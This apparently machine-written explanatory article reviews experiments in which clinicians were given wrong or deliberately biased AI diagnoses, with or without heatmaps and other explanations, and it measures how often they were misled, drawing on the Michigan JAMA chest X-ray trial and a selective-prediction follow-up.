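# Clinicians misled by incorrect AI diagnoses accompanied by explanations

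## How experiments measure the effect of wrong AI advice on clinicians

Doctors increasingly use software that proposes diagnoses from scans or patient records. Developers often attach an explanation to each diagnosis, partly in the hope that seeing the reasons will help doctors notice wrong diagnoses. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether this works by giving physicians wrong advice, often on purpose, and recording how they respond.

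In an early experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians in the United States and Canada viewed eight chest X-rays on a web page, each with a short patient history and some advice. The researchers told some of the physicians that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model that performed as well as experts, but human experts had written all of it. In two of the eight cases the diagnosis was wrong, and the researchers had composed a list of plausible findings to support it. The physicians then accepted, amended or replaced each diagnosis. Such a list could help physicians catch the error, because they can check the findings against the image, or it could make the wrong diagnosis easier to believe.

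### What the experimenters count

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it, even against contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) and later found it in medicine. It can lead to omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the user acts on a wrong recommendation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted the two separately in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

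Automation bias concerns how a clinician reached an answer, but experimenters mostly see only the answer. They can directly count over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. These terms are not always kept separate, and *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines the bias itself as a tendency to over-rely. Adherence is the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it shows up as higher adherence to right advice than to wrong. A physician who accepts all advice has 100% adherence and one who rejects all of it has 0%, but neither shows any discrimination.

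The unaided baseline is clinicians' accuracy on the same kind of case without AI advice. Without this baseline, researchers cannot know whether a clinician who gave the AI's wrong answer would have given the same answer alone.

Researchers get a baseline either by leaving one group without AI or by having each person answer first, then showing the advice and allowing a change of answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, mostly outside medicine, 20 of which used the second method. It lets researchers count how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and a wrong answer for right advice. It is somewhat unrealistic, because a doctor whose screen shows the AI's reading beside the scan never commits to an answer beforehand. Medical trials have used both methods.

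### Kinds of explanation

In this literature, an explanation is anything that accompanies an AI answer and is meant to show why the system gave it. For images, it is usually a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the model's output. A program computes the heatmap after the model has answered, for instance by calculating how much the answer would shift if each pixel changed slightly. A marked region is simpler, just a box or outline around the spot that the system has classed as abnormal. The two are easy to confuse on a screen, but a heatmap can highlight a part of the image that has no medical meaning if that part influenced the model's output.

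When a model works from a patient's record, its explanation is often feature-based, meaning it lists the patient characteristics said to have driven the recommendation, sometimes with a number for how strongly each one influenced it. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for calculating these numbers. Other systems show similar past cases with known answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared similar cases with feature lists. People who saw similar cases switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's right answer more often than people who saw feature lists. They were also worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, doing so at a rate 1.0 to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) than people who saw no explanation.

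Language models can also explain a diagnosis with a chain of thought, which sets out step by step how the model gets from the patient's findings to the diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) argue that a physician can compare each step with what they know and may find the one that fails. They also note that language models produce fluent, convincing text that contains errors, and that a detailed wrong argument could do more harm than a wrong answer with no explanation.

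How much an explanation helps may depend on how easily the clinician can check it. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can verify a box on a mammogram in a moment by looking there, whereas checking a diagnosis argued in prose takes much the same thinking as making the diagnosis. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial in the review tested it. Heatmaps and feature lists can be wrong about the model as well as the patient, because they are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction. Two such methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

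### The two-by-two design

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experimenter needs to vary independently whether the advice is right or wrong and whether it comes with an explanation. The best-known example of this four-condition design is the 2023 JAMA trial that Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises. If clinicians given wrong advice do better with an explanation than without one, the explanation helped them catch the error.

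Experiments also need conditions with correct advice, because an explanation that made physicians suspicious of all advice would seem to help when the advice was wrong. Only the conditions with correct advice would show how much good advice they rejected. Comparison with a group without AI shows whether clinicians who received advice, explained or not, did better or worse than those working alone.

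Lyell and colleagues show why a baseline is useful, though they did not vary explanations. They had 120 medical students in the final two years of their degree prescribe drugs for nine invented patients in a simulated electronic system. Each patient's list contained one dangerous prescription. Depending on the scenario, the system checked nothing, flagged the dangerous drug, or missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe one. With no checking, students missed the dangerous prescription 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and faulty ones raised it to 77.8%. Without the baseline, the researchers would have seen only a gap of about 70 points between correct and faulty alerts. With it, they could attribute about 41 of those points to the benefit of correct alerts and about 29 to the harm of faulty ones.

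Gaube and colleagues' experiment had no group that worked without advice. They varied whether the advice was accurate and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, and every physician received advice on every case. They considered human advice a fairer comparison because doctors do consult colleagues, and because judging someone else's diagnosis is a different task from making one's own. As a result, the difference between right and wrong advice in their data could come from good advice helping physicians, bad advice misleading them, or both. Wrong diagnoses also always came with supporting findings, so the experiment can't show whether the findings increased the effect of the wrong advice.

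Other experiments don't include incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a test of explanations in which the diagnostic advice was always correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. An explanation that simply persuades people to follow the advice will do well in such a test, because the advice is never wrong.

Some researchers also vary whether the explanation is correct. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling which contribution was listed beside which patient characteristic. Clinicians saw the scrambled list next to the model's dose and were not told it was scrambled. Those who read the list should find it less convincing than a correct one, unlike those who are reassured by the mere presence of a list.

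### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases. Clinicians' overall accuracy when they have its advice is then

accuracy with advice = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

Most AI systems are right most of the time, so clinicians' overall accuracy depends mainly on how they perform when the advice is correct. An explanation can improve that performance slightly, make clinicians much less accurate when the advice is wrong, and still raise their overall accuracy.

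The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The AI is right about 80 patients, so p is 0.8. Since there are only two answers, a clinician who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer.

| Condition | Accuracy on the 80 cases the AI gets right | Accuracy on the 20 cases it gets wrong | Overall accuracy | Adherence to right advice minus adherence to wrong |
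|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Advice alone | 80% | 50% | 74% | 30 points |
| Advice with explanation A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 30 points |
| Advice with explanation B | 85% | 60% | 80% | 45 points |

Explanation A raises overall accuracy from 74% with plain advice to 80%. But of the 20 patients the AI gets wrong, clinicians now get 8 right, compared with 10 with plain advice and 14 with no AI. They are no better at telling good advice from bad. They follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, and their overall accuracy rises because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. Explanation B produces the same overall accuracy by making clinicians better at telling good advice from bad, although they still do worse on the AI's errors than they would alone.

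If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, an explanation raises clinicians' overall accuracy whenever p times the gain on right advice exceeds (1 − p) times the loss on wrong advice. The more accurate the AI, the larger the loss on wrong advice can be without lowering overall accuracy. If p were 0.95, a 10-point loss on wrong advice would subtract half a point from overall accuracy.

A study outside medicine found something close to explanation A. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions by making them follow the advice more often, whether it was correct or not. Mishra and colleagues point out that, in general, team accuracy doesn't show whether people followed the AI more often or became better at distinguishing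 correct advice from incorrect advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% with no AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heatmap. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The heatmap may have had no effect, or it may have helped on some scans and hurt on others, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

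### Planted and naturally occurring errors

A planted error is a piece of wrong advice that the experimenters include deliberately. Its great advantage is control. Gaube and colleagues randomly chose which two of a physician's eight cases got the wrong diagnosis, so the same X-ray appeared with good advice for some people and bad advice for others, and differences in case difficulty did not distort the comparison. They also had six other radiologists confirm that the wrong advice was plausible. The weakness is that the experimenter chooses p. Sánchez objects to a well-known mammography experiment on these grounds, since 12 of its 40 test cases carried wrong advice, far more than a system in clinical use would produce. The choice of p can even reverse the main result. If the invented AI above were wrong in 60 cases out of 100 and the clinicians behaved just as before, overall accuracy would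 be 62% with plain advice and 60% with explanation A, and the same explanation would look harmful. Accuracy on wrong advice alone does not have this problem, though people may grow warier of a system they often see fail.

Naturally occurring errors are mistakes the AI made without the researcher's intervention. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, left the output of the language model GPT-4 unchanged, so its errors were not artificial. But the researcher gives up random assignment, and an AI may well fail on the cases that clinicians also find hard, so clinicians' low accuracy on those cases doesn't prove that the advice misled them. A baseline showing how clinicians do on the same cases without the AI addresses this problem. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* includes one. Its 22 physicians read 16 written cases, half with an AI's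 list of ten possible diagnoses and half without, and the list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16. Natural errors also tend to be few, and they can differ between conditions. On Spitzer and colleagues' 20 cases, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time when it gave a plain answer and 80% when it reasoned step by step, a difference of five errors versus four. Part of any advantage for the reasoning could therefore come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the difference reflects how doctors would use such a model, and they adjust for it statistically.

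Nearly all these experiments use vignettes, which are written patient cases, sometimes with images, instead of real patients. Planting a wrong diagnosis in a real patient's record would be unethical, and a vignette has a known right answer to score against. Researchers do not know whether vignettes exaggerate or understate the effect.

 

Gaube and colleagues point out that a web survey of ten to fifteen minutes cannot reproduce the risk of a real decision or the back-and-forth of a conversation about a patient. Physicians may take less care when nobody can come to harm, which would inflate over-reliance. A doctor on a ward also has more chances to catch the error, by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague. Other differences would make a survey understate over-reliance. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely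 to catch a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending, and none of these conditions applies to a volunteer with eight cases and no other patients waiting.

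## Hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased chest X-ray model

Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Michigan, and colleagues in engineering and medicine ran the JAMA trial with the two-by-two design, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave hospital clinicians predictions from an ordinary AI model and from a systematically biased one, which errs in the same way for one kind of patient or image. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps laid over the chest X-rays. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice.

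The participants were hospitalists (physicians who look after patients on hospital wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 of them, in 13 US states, completed at least one case in a web survey. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the model's predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

### The nine patients

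Each clinician worked through nine vignettes of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood supplied with oxygen. A vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician separately rated how likely it was that each of three diseases was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these. The researchers defined accuracy as the share of all ratings that agreed with the patient's reference diagnosis.

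The choice of condition matters because its cause is hard to diagnose and determines the treatment. Pneumonia calls for antibiotics, heart failure for diuretics and COPD for steroids, so a clinician who picks the wrong cause is likely to pick the wrong drug.

According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, the first two vignettes came without AI and supplied the baseline, and the next six included AI predictions in the form of a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three of the six used the standard model and three the biased one, and the clinicians did not know which they were looking at. The ninth replaced the AI with a consultation by a hypothetical colleague, which allows a comparison between advice from software and from a person. The researchers reported no result for that vignette in their abstract.

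This design measures each clinician's baseline on different patients, so nobody had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. However, each person's baseline rests on two vignettes, which always came before the AI, so any effect of practice or fatigue would be mixed up with the effect of the AI. The comparison between heatmaps and no heatmaps avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not.

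### How the researchers built the bias

The team's trial registration, copied on trials.co as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave a high likelihood of heart failure when the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. Another always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia when the patient was 80 or older. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular processing filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases still came from the standard model. The trial had six groups because each bias was shown either with or without heatmaps.

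All three biases pushed scores up, so the biased model gave a correct prediction for an 85-year-old with pneumonia and a false alarm for one without it. Two of the triggers also have some medical basis, since old people get pneumonia more often and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. A clinician could have found a high score for such a patient believable.

According to Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained a model to predict a patient's age from the X-ray, then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The model relied on signs of age, such as low bone density, and its heatmaps showed this. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap coloured an area of the lung. For a patient over 80 with no pneumonia, the biased model's heatmap coloured the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae.

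The researchers made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on image-recognition networks that contain many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For every filter, the method computes how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if that filter responded a little more strongly, averaged over the image. That average is the filter's weight. The colour at each position then comes from

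heat at a position = the sum, over all filters, of (filter's weight × filter's response at that position), with negative sums set to zero.

A bright region on the heatmap contains patterns that raise the score for a disease. The heatmap does not identify those patterns, and it leaves out anything that lowered the score. The trial's software showed a heatmap only when the score was above 50.

There was good reason to expect such maps to expose a bias. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, applied it to a classifier that sorted photographs of people into doctors and nurses. The classifier did worse than expected on new pictures, with 82% accuracy, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. It had learned a gender stereotype from its training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After retraining, its accuracy on a more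 balanced test set was 90%.

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* similarly argues that explanations should help clinicians resolve disagreements with an AI mostly when its error is systematic, because random errors are much harder to identify. The Michigan team tested a systematic error, the kind for which explanations looked most promising. US regulators had also called for AI models to come with explanations so that clinicians could review the reasoning.

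The test was also easy because the heatmaps clearly showed the irrelevant cue the model relied on, which heatmaps can fail to do. Pneumonia is a lung infection, and a clinician needs no special knowledge of AI to see that the coloured area is outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the predictions. If clinicians miss a flaw this visible, they are unlikely to notice when a model uses the right part of the lung for the wrong reason.

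### What happened to accuracy

The table below gives the trial's main results. The third column shows the baseline of 73.0% plus each change, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the same figures.

| Condition | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) |
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
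| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by roughly four times as much as the standard model raised it. Clinicians who saw heatmaps beside the biased predictions were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding), but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2).

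The researchers concluded in their abstract that the heatmaps "did not mitigate this harmful effect". The interval supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Heatmaps may have lowered accuracy by up to 2.7 points, or they may have recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, nearly two thirds. The trial was too small to show whether the heatmaps were useless or moderately useful. It does rule out a full recovery with some confidence, since the interval for clinicians with heatmaps was still at least 4.9 points below their baseline.

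The standard model's results need the same caution. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without, but the extra 1.5 points may not be due to the heatmaps, because the two intervals mostly overlap and the abstract contains no direct test of the difference.

Heatmaps did not clearly make clinicians trust all of the models' predictions more. If they had, accuracy would have risen with the standard model and fallen with the biased one, as it did with explanation A in the invented example earlier. Instead, estimated accuracy rose slightly with both, by 1.5 and 2.3 points respectively. The gap between the two barely changed, from 14.2 points without heatmaps to 13.5 with them. The simplest reading is that most clinicians did not use the heatmaps to judge the predictions.

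The Hospitalist also reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is expected, because the models could only err by finding disease that wasn't there. Clinicians believed the false alarms, and heatmaps did little to change that. On a real ward, such errors would lead to unnecessary antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, and might delay finding the true cause.

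Clinicians who saw the biased model without heatmaps still got 61.7% of their ratings right, and many of them rejected the bad advice or were never swayed by it. Michigan Engineering overstates the effect when it opens its account with the claim that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice from an AI. In the same account, it reports only that "some clinicians" diagnosed pneumonia in the patient whose bones the model had highlighted.

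The survey accompanying the vignettes suggests one reason the heatmaps did so little. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographic characteristics. Only 31.6% said they had used a clinical decision support tool before. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can rely on a patient's age has little reason to see a highlighted spine as a warning. They may take it for a quirk of the display, or suppose that the software has found something in the bones that they can't see. Jabbour similarly told Michigan Engineering that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. However, the researchers did not vary awareness experimentally, so the study doesn't establish whether better-informed clinicians would have done better.

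### How much bias cancels the benefit

The accuracy formula given earlier can show how common biased outputs would have to be before clinicians were better off without the AI. Let q be the share of outputs that are biased, and let the rest come from the standard model. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × (gain with the standard model) − q × (loss with the biased model).

This is zero when

q = gain ÷ (gain + loss).

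The AI improves clinicians' average accuracy only if the share of biased outputs is below q, the point at which the gain from unbiased outputs equals the loss from biased ones. Without heatmaps, the gain is 2.9 points and the loss 11.3, so q is 2.9 ÷ 14.2, or about 20%. With heatmaps, the gain is 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, so q is 4.4 ÷ 13.5, or about 33%.

Those central estimates are very uncertain. Pairing the smallest gain in the intervals with the largest loss, and the largest gain with the smallest loss, gives a range for the break-even point of 3% to 42% without heatmaps and 13% to 58% with them. The extremes are unlikely, because both figures would have to be off in the same direction, but the ranges overlap too much to establish from this trial that heatmaps raise the break-even point.

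The 20% could also be a share of either patients or individual predictions, because the researchers don't specify in their abstract whether the 11.3-point loss covers all three ratings in a biased vignette or only the rating for the disease on which the model was biased. If it covers all three, the break-even point is 20% of patients. If it covers only the biased rating, the break-even point is 20% of individual predictions, and the share of patients could be much higher, because a patient with one biased score still gets two standard ones. If clinicians gain the usual 2.9 points on those two, they lose an average of 1.8 points across the patient's three ratings, and biased outputs would have to reach about 61% of patients to cancel the benefit.

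The average also hides which patients the errors harm. Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients with respiratory failure are 80 or older, its AI has the age bias, and the loss applies to each patient as a whole. Clinicians' overall accuracy would rise by about 0.8 points, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would see a modest improvement and keep the system, even though accuracy for the oldest patients would fall by 11.3 points.

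Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors made the same point more generally in an editorial that accompanied the trial. AuntMinnie quotes them as writing that automation bias may benefit patients where a model performs well, but may harm them where it doesn't, as clinicians set aside their own judgement. A clinician's habit of going along with the AI can therefore be reasonable and still be dangerous. The habit helped with the standard model, and only the heatmap and the patient's data indicated which model was in use in the survey.

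### Objections to the researchers' reading

The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes their finding that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models." Critics can object that the trial used a poor kind of explanation, took place in a web survey rather than a hospital, and tested clinicians who had no preparation for the task.

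Heatmaps certainly explain little. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". To recognise the bias from a heatmap that highlighted the spine, a clinician had to work out that the model was responding to bone density, that bone density tracks age, and that the model was using age instead of signs of infection. A sentence such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is over 80" would have made those inferences unnecessary, but the trial can't show how clinicians would respond to such a sentence.

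But clinicians could have done better without the whole chain of inference. They only needed to notice that the model had based its prediction of a lung infection on areas outside the lungs, and to give the score less weight. So the weakness of heatmaps better explains why clinicians failed to identify the bias than why they kept following the predictions.

Hatherley and colleagues argue, with evidence from radiology, that heatmaps can work. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with heatmaps. They followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Radiologists read X-rays all day, whereas hospitalists usually have a radiologist's report to rely on. The Michigan researchers listed among their limitations that they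 had studied the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the explanations better. Their findings are therefore best limited to these clinicians and this kind of explanation.

The display rule is a more serious limit on heatmaps than any the critics raise. The software showed a heatmap only for scores above 50, so heatmaps could expose a bias that caused false alarms but not one that caused missed diagnoses. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Engineering that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that women are at lower risk. If the model missed a woman's heart failure for this reason, her score would be low and the clinician would see no heatmap. The trial tested only biases that raised scores, so its setup, if anything, favoured the heatmaps.

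The effect on a ward could be smaller or larger than in the survey. A biased model in daily use would make the same mistake for one elderly patient after another, and staff might notice the pattern when test results came back. Clinicians in the trial saw three biased vignettes, mixed with three standard ones, and were not shown outcomes. On the other hand, Khera and his co-authors expect the time pressure of ordinary clinical work to compound errors from automation bias. The biased model also supplied half of the AI predictions in the trial, which may have made clinicians warier than they would be at work. These differences affect how well the 11.3 points would apply to real patients, but not the comparison between the groups with and without heatmaps, which both answered the same kind of survey.

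The strongest objection is that the participants were unprepared, since many had never heard that AI could be biased. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who had no part in the trial, told The Hospitalist that researchers should study how to train clinicians to identify the limitations of AI. A short lesson on shortcuts, with a few examples of good and bad heatmaps, might have changed the result. Unlike the clinicians, the people who inspected heatmaps for the doctor-and-nurse classifier had built the model themselves and already knew that it performed badly on new pictures. Still, the trial was a fair test of what happens when a hospital adds heatmaps to a tool and assumes that its staff will know how to use them.

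### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians can't be relied on to reject bad predictions, perhaps the software should not show them. Much of the same group tested this approach in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In selective prediction, the AI withholds a prediction that is likely to do harm and asks the clinician to decide alone. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will behave exactly as if there were no AI. The researchers wanted to check that assumption.

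The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each saw nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a set of 45 cases based on real patients. They assessed the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's scores, and 134 saw some of the scores replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". The second group had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message to mean that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. Nobody saw heatmaps, and the errors occurred naturally in a model the researchers had trained to be accurate.

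The model made 135 predictions for the 45 patients, one per disease for each patient. The researchers marked 28 for withholding, using the known correct diagnoses to select every wrong prediction. They also included a few correct ones, about 11% of the 28, to make the selection slightly imperfect. The table gives clinicians' results on the conditions whose predictions were marked. A treatment counted as correct if it matched the patient's true diagnosis.

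| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Treatment accuracy | Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | Missed treatment (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 63% | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 53% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 62% | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points and their treatment accuracy by 12, both statistically significant. These drops are close to the 11.3 points in the JAMA trial, even though the errors this time were natural. The earlier abstract left open whether the 11.3 points were a drop on the biased diagnosis alone or an average over three ratings, only one of them biased. If they were an average, clinicians must have lost at least 34 points on the biased rating, more than three times the diagnostic loss here. The figure therefore seems likelier to refer to the biased diagnosis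 alone, in which case the break-even point of 20% is a share of predictions. The comparison doesn't settle the question, though, because a constant false alarm could mislead people more than an ordinary error does.

The newer data allow a better break-even calculation because they separate right predictions from wrong ones. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% to 86% when the AI was mostly right, a gain of 6 points, and fell by 10 points when it was wrong. The AI would therefore break even if 6 ÷ 16, or about 38%, of its predictions were wrong. The researchers classed 28 of the 135 predictions, or 21%, as inaccurate. At that rate the AI should raise diagnostic accuracy by about 2.7 points overall, close to the 2.9 points that the standard model added in the JAMA trial. That 2.9-point average probably also combined a larger gain on good predictions with a considerable loss on bad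 ones.

Clinicians working alone were less accurate on diagnoses the AI got wrong (63%) than on those it got right (80%). The model tended to fail on hard cases, so clinicians' own judgement was less reliable when they needed it to catch the model's errors.

Withholding the predictions helped more than heatmaps had. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, returned to 62%, almost the baseline. Treatment accuracy recovered only to 55%, 7 points below the baseline. That gap was not statistically significant, but the pattern of errors had shifted. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, while missed treatment stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% rate among clinicians working alone. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% without AI to 46% with withheld predictions, but not significantly. The evidence that withholding makes clinicians miss disease therefore comes mainly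 from the treatment data, which the researchers focused on because treatment is what affects patients.

Clinicians did not treat a withheld prediction as if there had been no AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the check at the start. Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to think something is likelier because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think first of heart failure. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when predictions were missing, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. This response to missing predictions could be harmful, since the researchers point to evidence that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

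Previous experience with decision support tools made little difference to how much wrong predictions misled clinicians. When the AI was wrong, treatment accuracy fell by 9 points among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools and by 12 points among the 181 who hadn't. Experience made more difference when the AI withheld its prediction, with the experienced group recovering all 9 points and the others only 3. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 10 points among physicians. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their advantage may have come from something other than their experience with AI.

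The main problem with this remedy is that the researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. They did this on purpose, to separate clinicians' reactions to withheld predictions from the quality of the method that withholds them. But software that knew which of its yes-or-no predictions were wrong could reverse them. A working system would have to guess from its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. It would be especially weak against the kind of bias in the JAMA trial, where the model gave every patient over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia, with no sign of uncertainty in its scores.

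## Radiologists and other physicians given wrong readings of X-rays and mammograms

The Michigan trials left open whether radiologists would be better at catching an AI's mistakes. Other researchers have tested this by giving radiologists a mix of right and wrong readings of chest X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Radiologists caught more of the errors than other physicians but still accepted a great many.

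### Advice from an AI or from a colleague

Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians for a 2021 experiment with eight chest X-rays. Physicians in the second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each participant saw eight diagnoses, two of which were wrong, and the advice appeared to come from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

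Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians were 37.5 points more accurate. The source of the advice made no significant difference to the physicians' diagnoses.

Those two gaps look alike, but they conceal a big difference between the groups. The researchers scored a physician as correct for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, even if the diagnosis the physician offered instead was also wrong. Under that rule,

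accuracy gap = adherence to right advice − (1 − adherence to wrong advice) = adherence to right advice + adherence to wrong advice − 1.

The gap therefore grows when physicians accept more advice of either kind. It measures how readily they follow advice, whereas discrimination is the difference between the two adherence rates.

Gaube and colleagues report other results from which those rates can be calculated. They give the share of physicians who rejected both wrong diagnoses and the share who rejected neither, so the rest must have rejected exactly one. These shares give the rate of adherence to wrong advice, and the accuracy gap then gives the rate of adherence to right advice. Only the first and third rows of the table come directly from the researchers.

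| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Adherence to wrong advice | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Adherence to right advice | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Discrimination | 40.9 points | 13.1 points |

Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses nine times in ten and wrong ones about half the time. The other physicians accepted correct diagnoses only slightly more often than wrong ones, so specialist training helped radiologists distinguish between the two.

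Gaube and colleagues concluded that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice and others critical of it. Two wrong cases per person are too few to establish that. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would reject both and a quarter neither by luck alone, which is close to what happened. For the other physicians, the same calculation predicts that 14% would reject both and 39% neither, and the observed figures were 17% and 42%. There may be a small group of reliable sceptics, but the data would look much the same without one. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as years of experience or attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would be misled.

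The physicians also rated each piece of advice on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. When radiologists believed advice came from an AI, they rated it about half a point lower but followed it just as often. Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. Many physicians apparently had some doubt about the wrong advice but accepted it anyway.

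Some errors were harder to catch than others. The advice made the most difference in two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs, where readers often miss abnormalities. In another case, the patient had a broken rib and the wrong advice was a lung nodule. Overlapping ribs can look like a nodule on an X-ray, so a physician looking for one could find something to support the advice.

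Gaube and colleagues suspect that this happened often. Doctors usually examine a patient's images themselves before asking a colleague, but software may show its diagnosis first, which encourages them to look for evidence that confirms it. The researchers suggest that showing advice only on request might help.

### Arrows on advice that was always right

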